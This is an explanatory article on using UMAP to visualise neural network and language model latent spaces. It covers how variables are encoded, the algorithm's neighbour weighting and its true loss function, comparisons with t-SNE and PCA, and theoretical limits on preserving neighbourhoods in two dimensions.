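# UMAP plots of neural network latent spaces: what clusters and gradients show about encoded variables

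## What a latent space is and what a UMAP plot of it is used for

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It is designed to keep nearby points in the data close together on the plot. Biologists use it to plot cells and geneticists use it to plot populations. Researchers who study neural networks apply it to the vectors a network computes between its input and output. They colour each point by a property of the corresponding input and look for groups and trends.

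### From an input to a latent vector

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Each layer then updates every token's vector, partly with information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is a latent vector, and the space of such vectors is the latent space. Papers also call a latent vector an activation, a hidden state or an embedding. The term "embedding" causes confusion because it is also a common name for a two-dimensional UMAP plot.

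*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model with 26 layers and latent vectors of 2,304 numbers. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 520 latent vectors, one per token per layer, so anyone making a plot has to choose among them.

Designers make the vectors this long because each one has to encode many properties at once, such as the current word, the language of the text, its topic and what might come next. In two or three dimensions these properties would interfere with each other. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the value along one direction barely affects the values read along the others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger version of this idea, the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more properties than it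 has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. One result is that a single coordinate of a latent vector often has no single clear meaning. The paper reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Latent vectors encode a variable if someone can recover its value from them. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict the variable from the vectors. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Although the model receives token numbers instead of characters, a linear probe on its latent vectors after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The vectors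 therefore encode the character count. A network may not use every variable it encodes, but the researchers showed that Haiku uses this one.

### Three ways to encode a variable

A categorical variable can appear as separate groups. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives breed of dog as an example. If a network has a separate direction for each breed, the vectors for sentences about poodles gather around one centre and those for sentences about beagles around another. Few vectors fall in between, because few sentences are about something between the two breeds.

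A network can instead encode a quantity along a straight direction. Suppose the latent vector for a place name is roughly a fixed vector, plus the latitude times some direction v, plus everything else the network encodes about the place. A probe then recovers the latitude by measuring how far the vector extends along v. Engels and colleagues list earlier studies that found longitude, latitude and people's birth and death years encoded this way. This encoding doesn't require gaps or groups among the vectors, and v may account for only a small fraction of their total variation.

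A quantity can also run along a curve, or around a ring if its values are cyclic. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) show that the years of the twentieth century lie along a bending curve in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and that colour names lie around a loop in the order of the colour wheel. They also state that if values and vector directions match one to one and continuously, the set of directions has the same topology as the set of values. An interval therefore gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and a variable with m separate values gives m separate points.

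Character count also belongs here, even though a linear probe recovers it well. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the latent vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the counts formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix from one side. A high probe score therefore shows that the count can be recovered, but doesn't show what shape the counts form.

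Gurnee and colleagues argue that a network bends a simple number through six dimensions as a compromise. A separate perpendicular direction for each of 150 counts would waste space, and a single straight line is not expressive enough, but a rippling curve keeps the values distinguishable with a moderate number of dimensions. Modell and colleagues conclude something similar by considering what later layers need to read. A gentle arc is enough if they need only the number itself. If they also need its square, its cube and so on, and can read these only linearly, the curve has to wind through more dimensions.

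Real cases do not always fit neatly into these types, and the best-known one is disputed. Engels and colleagues found the vectors for the days of the week arranged in a ring, in calendar order, and showed that two language models use such rings to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They also found that phrases such as "early morning" moved the vectors slightly towards the neighbouring day, which suggested that the ring encodes continuous time.

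Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that reading on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Pushing a weekday's latent vector along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Ordinary web text also did not fill the arcs between the days after the researchers subtracted the shift that surrounding words cause in all seven days alike. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle.

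That result concerns a variable with only seven values, and the researchers leave continuous variables such as colour to later work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that model outputs change smoothly as one moves the latent vector along the curve for tasks such as naming a colour or describing a temperature. So some curves may well be fully continuous, even if the weekday ring is not.

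### Nearest neighbours, PCA and t-SNE

A latent vector's nearest neighbours are the vectors in the sample closest to it. Linking every vector to its k nearest neighbours gives a neighbour graph, and following the links lets us measure distance along a bent shape instead of straight across it. Modell and colleagues did this for the curve of years with k = 10. They ranked the vectors by their distance from 1900 through the graph and recovered the order of the years almost exactly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

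Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older, dating from the early twentieth century. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. A PCA plot shows the vectors' positions along the first two directions. The plot is a linear projection, so it doesn't bend the data, and one can calculate what share of the variance it retains. That share can be small. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors, and found that the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. A two-dimensional projection can also hide structure in other directions. The weekday ring looks fairly flat and round in two components, but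 Modell and colleagues found that it weaves up and down through a third.

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, gives up on long distances and concentrates on neighbours. It places the dots so that near neighbours in the data stay near each other in the picture while other pairs end up apart. The reason for caring so little about long distances is that in high-dimensional data most distances come out nearly the same, and no arrangement on a flat page can reproduce that. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA gave de Bodt and colleagues a fuzzy cloud, whereas t-SNE and UMAP both gave islands that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

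### Where UMAP came from and what researchers plot with it

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the method in *UMAP* (2018). They wanted a technique that had a firm mathematical basis, which they drew from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology, and that could run on very large datasets. UMAP builds a neighbour graph and then lays it out on the page. When the paper appeared, researchers in bioinformatics, materials science and machine learning were already using preliminary versions of the software.

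UMAP's inventors described it as competitive with t-SNE in visual quality, faster, and arguably better at preserving the large-scale layout of the data. Later work has found a smaller difference between the two methods. The review by de Bodt and colleagues, including McInnes, one of UMAP's inventors, places them close together on one spectrum. UMAP pulls linked points together more strongly, so its groups are more compact and pronounced. Across four test datasets, t-SNE preserved nearest neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to match all distances, best reproduced large-scale distances.

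The most direct use of UMAP on a neural network is to map its hidden states, with one dot per input or per token. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) maps hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMa models with both PCA and UMAP, using vectors collected at several points within each layer.

Other maps show features instead of inputs. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one wide middle layer. Researchers train it to reproduce latent vectors while keeping most of the middle units at zero. Each middle unit is a feature and has a direction in the latent space. The autoencoder approximates any latent vector as a fixed offset plus a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by its unit's value. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing.

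Researchers usually give the autoencoder several times more features than the latent vectors have dimensions. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2b, for example, split 2,304 dimensions into 16,384 features. That is too many to read through by hand, so researchers want a map of them. Bricken and colleagues published an early map that placed 4,096 features from one autoencoder and 512 from another in the same plane. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, later presented an interactive map for a far larger model.

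Dots can represent different things on different feature maps. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had one language model write a short description of each of 36,864 features, turned the descriptions into vectors with a second model, and mapped the vectors with a method related to UMAP. Li and colleagues also mapped descriptions. Two dots lie close together on such a map because their descriptions are similar, so the map shows the original network's latent space only indirectly.

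Researchers also use UMAP to compare latent spaces across a network's layers, with one plot per layer, or across networks trained differently. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) plotted every layer of the model Qwen3-4B as it did arithmetic. It used a variant called Aligned UMAP, which aligns each layer's plot with the previous layer's.

### Two inferences, and the case for treating the plot as an instrument

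People who see separate clusters in a UMAP plot tend to conclude that the network has categories, and those who see colour change smoothly across the plot tend to conclude that it represents a quantity. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, shows UMAP plots of final-layer hidden states from several models and interprets the clusters as distinct semantic and syntactic categories.

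Both conclusions take two steps, from the picture to the latent space and from the latent space to what the network does, and either step can fail. In *The Shape of Addition*, the late-layer pictures show separate curves, although another view in the same paper shows one continuous shape. The paper attributes the breaks to Aligned UMAP, which tore the shape apart by holding the dots near their positions from earlier layers. The second step can fail with the weekday ring, which would look like a smooth cycle if coloured by day, although evidence from Gupta and colleagues indicates that the model does not treat it as one.

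De Bodt and colleagues treat such plots as tools for exploratory data analysis, the practice of looking at data without a fixed hypothesis. The statistician John Tukey championed this practice in the 1970s and said that "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated." On this view, a projection works like a microscope. It makes visible something that was already there, and the researcher then has to find out what it is. One example from De Bodt and colleagues is a cluster of retracted papers that appeared in a map of biomedical abstracts. Wrong labels and duplicated samples can be found the same way. Once the research is done, the plot can also guide readers through the data and let them check the claims against what they see.

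Some critics have compared two-dimensional plots to art or to reading tea leaves, and have called on scientists to give them up because reducing data to two dimensions must distort it. De Bodt and colleagues agree that the plots distort data but think the criticism is uneven. Clustering algorithms also depend on subjective choices and arguably distort the data more, since they force every point into a cluster, yet they attract less criticism. The reviewers attribute the difference to how immediately people take in a picture, which makes plots useful but also makes false impressions hard to shake off.

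They advise that a two-dimensional plot should not be used to support definitive statements about the data, and that regression, classification and clustering should be done on the higher-dimensional vectors. Some neural network research already uses UMAP this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which maps the autoencoder features of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, gives UMAP a "primarily exploratory and qualitative role".

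De Bodt and colleagues summarise user studies in which people treated the methods as black boxes and preferred eye-catching plots. A plot's visual appeal depends partly on how cleanly the classes separate, so a researcher who tries a dozen settings and publishes the most attractive result will tend to publish one with distinct clusters. De Bodt and colleagues ask researchers to report which methods and settings they tried and to include the alternative plots as supplementary material.

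## How UMAP turns latent vectors into a picture

UMAP works in two stages. It first links each latent vector to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight between 0 and 1. It then draws one dot for each vector and moves the dots until linked dots lie close together. The second stage barely uses the original vectors, so the picture can show little that the links leave out.

McInnes and colleagues justify both stages with a theory of fuzzy simplicial sets, which are like graphs but can also contain triangles and higher-dimensional pieces, each with a degree of membership. The software keeps only the points and links, because the higher-dimensional pieces require too much computation. Readers who want to skip the topology can therefore follow the whole method as a series of operations on a weighted graph, and the paper includes a description in those terms.

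### Finding neighbours and weighting the links

The user chooses a distance measure and a number of neighbours, k (the n_neighbors setting). In umap-learn, the standard Python version, the defaults are straight-line distance and 15 neighbours (*UMAP API Guide*). Comparing all pairs among 100,000 latent vectors would take about five billion distance calculations, so the software finds neighbours approximately. It starts with a rough list of neighbours for each point and improves it by checking those neighbours' own neighbours. McInnes and colleagues cite a running time for this search that grows roughly as n^1.14 for n points.

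Raw distances would make poor weights because they vary with density. In a dense region, a point's 15 neighbours may all lie within a distance of 1, while in a sparse region the nearest one may be 50 away. UMAP assumes that the data cover some curved surface evenly, which is where the "Uniform" in its name comes from. Under this assumption, a region looks sparse because distances there are measured on the wrong scale, so each point needs its own distance scale.

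Two numbers define the ruler for a given point. The first, ρ, is the distance to its nearest neighbour, ignoring any distance of exactly zero. The second, σ, sets the unit of length. The software searches for the σ that satisfies

Σ exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ) = log₂(k)

where the sum runs over the point's k neighbours and d is the distance to each. Each term of the sum is the weight of one link. Subtracting ρ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, so every point has at least one link at full strength. Dividing by σ makes the weights of all points add up to the same total. McInnes and colleagues chose log₂(k) as that total because it worked well in experiments.

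Suppose a latent vector has four neighbours at distances 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6. Then ρ is 2.0 and the weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. They add up to 1.88 when σ = 0.2 and 2.22 when σ = 0.3, so σ lies between these values, at about 0.232.

| Distance d | d − ρ | Weight exp(−(d − ρ)/0.232) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

If all four neighbours are ten units further away, at 12.0, 12.1, 12.3 and 12.6, ρ becomes 12.0. The differences in the second column stay the same, and so do σ and the weights.

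The software gives slightly different numbers for this example because it counts each point as its own first neighbour (McInnes, *Source code for umap.umap_*). Four other points therefore correspond to n_neighbors = 5 and a target of log₂(5), or about 2.32, which makes σ about 0.337 and the weights 1, 0.74, 0.41 and 0.17.

UMAP scales distances separately around each point, so the link between two points usually has a different weight in each direction. The weight from i to j may be 0.65 while the weight from j to i is only 0.27, or 0 if i isn't among j's neighbours. UMAP combines the two weights p and q into p + q − pq, which gives 0.74 for weights of 0.65 and 0.27. If p and q were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens.

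Under this rule, two points are linked if either one has the other as a near neighbour. An outlier far from every group is not a near neighbour of any other point, but it still has a nearest neighbour of its own, and that link gets the full weight of 1 whether the distance is 5 or 500. The outlier may well end up in the picture next to a group that is far from it in the latent space.

### Why stretching or shifting the distances changes nothing

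The two worked lists are an example of a general rule. Replacing every distance d with s·d + c doesn't change the graph, as long as s is positive and all distances stay above zero. The order of the distances stays the same, so each point keeps the same neighbours. The nearest distance ρ becomes s·ρ + c, so the difference d − ρ becomes s·(d − ρ). The new solution to the equation for σ is s·σ, and it is the only one because the sum rises steadily as σ grows. Dividing the new difference by the new σ cancels s, so every weight is the same as before.

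Exact duplicates are an exception. UMAP ignores zero distances when it sets ρ, but a shift moves a duplicate to distance c, making it the nearest neighbour that defines ρ. The other weights then change. Stretching alone doesn't change them, because duplicates stay at distance zero.

Another exception is the code's lower limit on σ, which McInnes sets at one thousandth of the average distance in the point's neighbour list. Stretching the distances multiplies both σ and the limit by s, so the rule still holds. Shifting them raises the limit but leaves σ unchanged, so a large enough shift breaks the rule. In the worked example, where the software's σ is 0.337, the four neighbours would have to be about 421 units away and differ by only 0.6 for the limit to apply. The limit therefore matters only when a point's neighbours are almost equally far from it, with differences of around 0.1% of the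 distance. It then makes σ larger than the equation requires and the weights more equal.

Ignoring scale in this way is useful for high-dimensional data, where most distances are nearly the same, because subtracting ρ makes the small remaining differences easier to see. But it also makes a point with neighbours at a distance of 12 look just like one with neighbours at a distance of 2.

The argument also applies to part of a dataset. If a dataset has two groups of vectors and every vector's listed neighbours all belong to its own group, scaling up only one group tenfold gives the same graph.

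### The starting layout

Next the dots need initial positions. By default UMAP uses a spectral layout, which tries to keep linked points together by making the sum of w·‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² over all links as small as possible, where w is the weight of the link and yᵢ and yⱼ are the positions of its two ends. Placing all the dots on one spot would reduce the sum to zero, so the method fixes the overall spread of the layout in advance. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian,

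L = D^(−1/2) (D − W) D^(−1/2)

where W contains the link weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each point's total weight. The first eigenvector carries no information about groups, so UMAP skips it and uses the next two as the horizontal and vertical positions. The code then stretches each axis separately to run from 0 to 10.

Sometimes the graph has separate pieces with no links between them. The eigenvectors then don't determine where the pieces should lie relative to each other, so umap-learn averages the data vectors in each piece and makes a spectral layout of the averages, according to the comments in Debian's packaged copy of *spectral.py*. The R version of UMAP, uwot, starts from PCA instead in such cases, so the placement of the pieces in the plot can depend on which software made it.

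The initial layout affects the large-scale arrangement of the final plot. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman argued in 2021 that UMAP's supposed advantage over t-SNE in preserving large-scale structure comes mostly from its spectral initialization, since t-SNE does about as well when it starts from a similar layout.

McInnes's code now displays a warning that a future release will switch to a different optimiser and a different initialisation, which lays out a simplified graph first and then expands it. The same latent vectors will then give a different picture under the default settings.

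### Pulling linked dots together and pushing others apart

To compare the page with the graph, UMAP turns the distance d between two dots into a similarity between 0 and 1:

v = 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b))

The software normally chooses a and b to fit an ideal curve set by min_dist. That curve stays at 1 up to a distance of min_dist and then falls off exponentially. UMAP uses an approximation because the ideal curve has a corner and the optimiser requires a smooth slope. With the default min_dist of 0.1, a is about 1.6 and b about 0.9. Two dots 0.1 apart then have a similarity of 0.97, two dots 1 apart have 0.38, and two dots 5 apart have 0.03. A larger min_dist keeps the curve near 1 for longer, so linked dots can sit further apart without penalty. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

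According to the 2018 paper, UMAP looks for positions that minimise the cross-entropy between the link weights w and the similarities v:

−Σ [ w·log(v) + (1 − w)·log(1 − v) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of points. Its first part pulls linked dots together, and its second part pushes dots apart. The push is at nearly full strength for almost every pair, because almost all pairs have w = 0. The total would be lowest if v equalled w for every pair, and the plot would then reproduce the graph exactly.

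Computing the push for every pair would be slow, so the software samples. In each pass over the graph, it selects links with a probability that depends on their weight and moves the two ends of each selected link towards each other. It then pushes one end away from each of five randomly chosen points (five is the default for negative_sample_rate). The steps start large and shrink to zero. By default there are 500 passes for datasets of up to 10,000 points and 200 for larger ones. Before starting, the code deletes links too weak to be selected even once on average. With 200 passes, these are links weaker than 1/200 of the strongest.

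### The loss that UMAP really minimises

The sampling changes what the algorithm does. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of all the sampled moves. They found that the pull on linked dots matches the published formula, but the push is far weaker than the formula specifies.

One can see why by following a single pair. With 15 neighbours, the weights of a point's links add up to about log₂(15), or 3.9, so the software selects about four of them in each pass. Each selection comes with m random pushes, shared out among all n points. A given pair therefore experiences a push of about 3.9·m/n per pass. The exact expression is

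r = (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)·m / (2n)

where Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the total link weights of the two points. For 10,000 points and the default m = 5, r is about 0.002, whereas the published formula calls for 1 − w, which is 1 for nearly all pairs. On a dataset of gene activity in cells of the worm *C. elegans*, Damrich and Hamprecht found that 1 − w averaged 0.9999 while r never exceeded 0.0043. A later paper, *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), gives essentially the same expression for the weakened push, and adds that using the published loss as written produces too much repulsion in practice.

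With a different push, the ideal similarity for a pair also changes. It is no longer w but

w / (w + r)

This is 0 when w is 0 and close to 1 for nearly every link, weak or strong. The next table applies it to the four weights from the worked example, in a plot of 10,000 points with the default settings. Each distance is how far apart the pair would settle if no other points interfered.

| Link weight w | Resting distance, published loss | Ideal similarity, actual loss | Resting distance, actual loss |
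|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.993 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 3.0 | 0.976 | 0.10 |

The published loss would place the fourth neighbour three units away, but the actual loss pulls it to a tenth of a unit away, almost on top of the others. This is why UMAP contracts groups too much. The actual loss also penalises errors on linked pairs hundreds of times more heavily than errors on unlinked pairs, so when the two conflict, UMAP tends to contract the group.

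Damrich and Hamprecht demonstrated the effect on data that was already two-dimensional. They sampled 1,000 points from a flat ring with some width and gave them to UMAP, with the correct picture as the starting layout. After 10,000 passes the ring was still round, but its width had shrunk almost to a line. They then scored several layouts with UMAP's published loss, where lower is better. UMAP's result scored about 70,200, and a layout with every point infinitely far from every other scored about 63,000. UMAP would therefore push the points far apart if it minimised its published loss.

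The same thing happens in the real worm data. A group called the seam cells spreads out in two directions in a PCA plot but is nearly a line in the UMAP plot. Thin threads in a UMAP plot of latent vectors are therefore not enough to conclude that the vectors vary along only one dimension.

In another test on the worm data, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the weights, so that the furthest of a point's 30 neighbours received the strongest link and the nearest received the weakest. The picture came out much the same, and they thought it was slightly better. UMAP mostly reproduces which points are neighbours, and the calculation of ρ and σ adds little. This also helps to explain why UMAP works on so many datasets that are far from uniform.

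Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that an unintended effect of UMAP's sampling helps it produce good pictures. A dataset has far more unlinked pairs of points than linked ones, so under the published loss, the repulsion between unlinked pairs would overwhelm the attraction between linked ones. Sampling brings total repulsion and total attraction to about the same size, which may make a good layout easier to find.

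### The spectrum from t-SNE to spectral layouts

Like UMAP, t-SNE pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, so some or all of the difference between the two methods may come from how they balance these forces. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) multiplies the pull in t-SNE by a number called the exaggeration factor. A factor of 1 gives standard t-SNE. As the factor grows without limit, the layout approaches a spectral layout (also called Laplacian eigenmaps) like the one UMAP starts from.

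On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, t-SNE with a factor of 1 gave ten groups with little white space between them. At 4, the groups shrank, leaving more white space, and similar-looking digits such as 4, 7 and 9 moved closer together. At 30, all the groups joined up. UMAP's picture closely resembled the one at 4. On most of the other datasets Böhm and colleagues compared, UMAP best matched t-SNE with a factor between 4 and 15.

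They traced the stronger pull to UMAP's sampling rather than to its topological theory or weight calculation. When they raised the number of random pushes per link from 5 to 500 and then 2,000, using 6,000 of the digits, the picture expanded and the white space between groups shrank. When they also weakened each push in proportion, the picture did not change. The empty space around an island therefore depends partly on how the software samples and on the number of points, n, because the effective push is proportional to 1/n.

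UMAP's position on the spectrum makes it less accurate locally than standard t-SNE. For each image, Böhm and colleagues took the 15 nearest neighbours in the data and counted how many were still among the 15 nearest in the picture. Standard t-SNE kept 34% of them, or about five out of 15. At a factor of 4 the share fell to 12%, fewer than two out of 15, and UMAP scored about the same. Two dots that touch in a UMAP plot of this kind probably come from the same region of the data, but they are usually not among each other's 15 nearest neighbours there.

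In return, a stronger pull preserves continuity better. Böhm and colleagues showed this with 20 round clouds of points in 50 dimensions, spaced evenly along a line and close enough that a few neighbour links joined each cloud to the next. They started from random positions so that only the forces could organise the picture. When they multiplied the pull by 30, t-SNE recovered the line but almost hid the clouds. Multiplying it by 2 showed the clouds but recovered the line only in pieces. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clouds and lost the line completely.

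These data contain both 20 groups and one continuous order, so none of the pictures is simply wrong. But a reader would infer categories from the t-SNE plot alone and a continuous quantity from the plot at 30 alone. UMAP's picture falls between the two, and its setting for the strength of the push has a limited usable range. Böhm and colleagues could weaken the push without difficulty, but large increases failed, probably because the optimisation no longer settled.

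### UMAP as approximate spectral clustering

Spectral clustering is an older way to divide a graph into groups. It computes eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, uses them as coordinates, and groups points with similar coordinates. These groups tend to have many links within them and few between them. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (Yang, 2026) proves that the part of UMAP's loss that pulls dots together is closely related to the quantity that spectral clustering minimises.

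The pull contributes −w·log(v) for each link. If the similarity v were a Gaussian curve, exp(−d²/2τ), where the constant τ sets its width, each link would contribute w·d²/2τ. The total pull would then be a constant times the sum of w·d² over the links, which is exactly the sum that spectral clustering minimises.

UMAP's own curve has a heavier tail. When b = 1, a link contributes w·log(1 + a·d²), which is close to w·a·d² for small d. The match is therefore a first-order approximation, good for dots that lie close together and poor for distant ones. With a = 1.6, the approximation is about 7% too high at a distance of 0.3 and 67% too high at 1. The default b is about 0.9, so in ordinary use the pull is not quite quadratic even at short range.

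The push is a separate term, which Yang treats as a safeguard against all the dots collapsing onto one spot, but it has a larger effect than that. In experiments by Böhm and colleagues, the spectral layout put the digits 4, 7 and 9 on top of one another, and the strength of the push determined whether separate groups were visible at all. Yang's title is therefore somewhat stronger than the proof supports. UMAP starts from a spectral solution and keeps a similar pull, but the finished picture can look very different.

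The result still helps in reading a plot, because it shows that UMAP tends to bring together points with many neighbour links among themselves and few to the rest. Such a group need not be compact, round or far from the other points. For example, a long curved strand of latent vectors qualifies if its points link mainly to one another.

### What is lost on the way

UMAP first discards absolute distance, when it divides by σ. The resulting graph doesn't record whether a point's neighbours were 2 or 12 units away. It also doesn't record distances beyond the neighbour list, so a vector that just misses the list gets the same weight, 0, as the most remote vector in the dataset.

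UMAP also loses information about density at the same step, because it rescales the distances around each point until its neighbours fill a standard amount of space. A tight group of 1,000 latent vectors and a loose group of 1,000 can therefore appear as islands of similar size, even if one was ten times as wide as the other. The size of an island reflects the number of points in it more than how much they vary. A later variant, densMAP, adds a term that preserves local density.

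The distance between two islands is even less informative. Any links between the islands pull them together, but the same few links can produce a gap of 4 units in one run and 8 in another. If no links join them, only the push acts between them, and it fades quickly with distance. With the default curve, two dots 10 units apart repel each other about 400 times more weakly than two dots 1 unit apart. The islands drift until the push becomes negligible or the passes run out, and where they stop depends heavily on where they started. A spectral start carries some information about which islands are related, so the arrangement isn't pure chance, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how different two groups of latent vectors are.

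Unlike the axes of a PCA plot, UMAP's axes have no meaning. UMAP's forces depend only on the distances between dots, so rotating or reflecting the whole plot gives an equally good solution. A dot's horizontal position has no unit and doesn't correspond to any direction in the latent space, even when the axis is labeled "UMAP 1".

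## Deciding whether UMAP suits the question

Other methods can keep some of what UMAP discards, such as long distances or density, but two dimensions are too few to keep everything. The choice of method therefore depends on the question, and some questions are best answered without a plot.

### What no flat picture can preserve

Suppose a latent vector has six near neighbours, no two of which are near each other. A faithful two-dimensional plot would place all six dots within some distance r of the central dot and more than r from one another. This is impossible because at least two of the six must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the central dot, which puts them at most r apart. A flat plot has room for only five such neighbours, while a space of 2,304 dimensions has room for thousands, for instance two along each axis.

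Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that nearly all large graphs run into this problem. They take a graph with n points and give each point v a position f(v). The layout "α-preserves" the graph if there is a distance r > 0 such that, for every two points u and v,

- if u and v are neighbours, f(u) and f(v) are less than r apart;
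- if they are not, f(u) and f(v) are at least α·r apart.

When α = 1, linking every pair closer than r recovers the whole graph from the picture. A smaller α lets some non-neighbours be closer together than some neighbours. Either way, the requirement is fairly mild, because it doesn't restrict how far apart non-neighbours are once they are past the threshold.

Their measure of dimension is the doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. A flat page has doubling dimension 3, because four half-sized discs can't cover a disc but eight can. The main theorem holds for n > 82 and any α between 0 and 2. All but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the graphs on n points need

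d ≥ (log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

The right-hand side grows without limit as n grows, but the value for the page stays at 3, so a typical graph doesn't fit on a page when n is large enough.

When α = 1, "large enough" means about a million points, which is more than most plots contain. But the theorem covers any kind of space, including strangely curved ones. Snoeck and colleagues have a far stronger result for ordinary Euclidean space. When α = 1, nearly every graph of n points needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, so a flat page is ruled out for nearly every graph of 49 or more points.

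One could object that a typical graph in these theorems links half of all pairs, whereas UMAP links each point to about 15 others. A further theorem covers graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and there the required dimension grows almost as fast as log n. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each, the formula gives only 1.6, so it doesn't exclude a page. But the reasoning behind it does, once one applies it to a page directly:

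1. In nearly all such graphs, 14 links are enough to get from any point to any other. Linked dots are less than r apart, so the whole picture is less than 14r across.
2. Pick a point, discard its 16 neighbours, and repeat with the points that remain. This yields at least 588 points, no two of which are neighbours.
3. Those 588 dots have to be at least r apart. Dots spaced like that on a page spread over at least (√588 − 1)r, or about 23r, which is more than 14r.

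These theorems don't show that UMAP will fail on any particular dataset, because the neighbour graphs of real latent vectors are not random and some graphs are easy to draw. For example, vectors along a curve form a chain, and vectors that are all neighbours of each other can be drawn at a single spot. But the theorems do mean that we can't assume UMAP will succeed, especially if each vector's neighbours lie in many different directions.

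Clear clusters help less than one might hope. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs with k planted groups, where two points are linked with probability p inside a group and q between groups. With high probability such a graph needs a dimension of at least

[(1 − ξ) log n + ξ log(k/2c)] / log(8/α), where ξ = p − q + pq

and c reflects how unequal the groups are. If all members of a group are neighbours (p = 1), ξ equals 1, the log n term vanishes and only the number of groups matters. If half of them are and links between groups are rare, about half of the log n term remains. And if α is above 1, the requirement grows with log n even when p = 1.

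This is consistent with a 2018 proof by Arora, Hu and Kothari that t-SNE displays sufficiently well-separated clusters. The proof concerns which cluster a point belongs to, not which points are next to it. A UMAP plot can likewise put nearly every point in the right cluster and still get most of the arrangement within the cluster wrong, as happened with the handwritten digits.

### Which tasks suit which methods

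In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers use these plots for. They collected 136 papers from visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for analysing data by eye. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The team sorted the uses into seven tasks, then reviewed earlier benchmarks and user studies to see which methods preserve what each task requires.

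They concluded that UMAP and t-SNE suit finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) suit comparing distances between points or between clusters, comparing how dense clusters are, and judging how separate labelled classes are. UMAP and t-SNE treat two points as either neighbours or not, which is enough for the first three tasks, but the other four require treating distance as a quantity, as PCA and MDS do.

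How well UMAP shows labelled classes matters most for neural networks, because researchers often colour UMAP plots of latent vectors by class and look for separation. Jeon and colleagues say that UMAP and t-SNE are good at showing how much classes mix but exaggerate the distance between them. A plot in which two classes overlap is therefore more informative than one in which they are far apart.

Their conclusion about outliers seems less secure. It rests largely on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which participants identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But because of how UMAP weights links between points, it can place a remote outlier right next to a group.

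Jeon and colleagues count a paper as misusing a method if it uses the method for a task that depends on structure the method doesn't aim to preserve. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, but UMAP had the highest rate among the four main methods. The rate for PCA and MDS was around 50%, so UMAP's must be at least about that. Papers published after two well-known guides, one to t-SNE in 2016 and one to UMAP in 2019, showed the same pattern.

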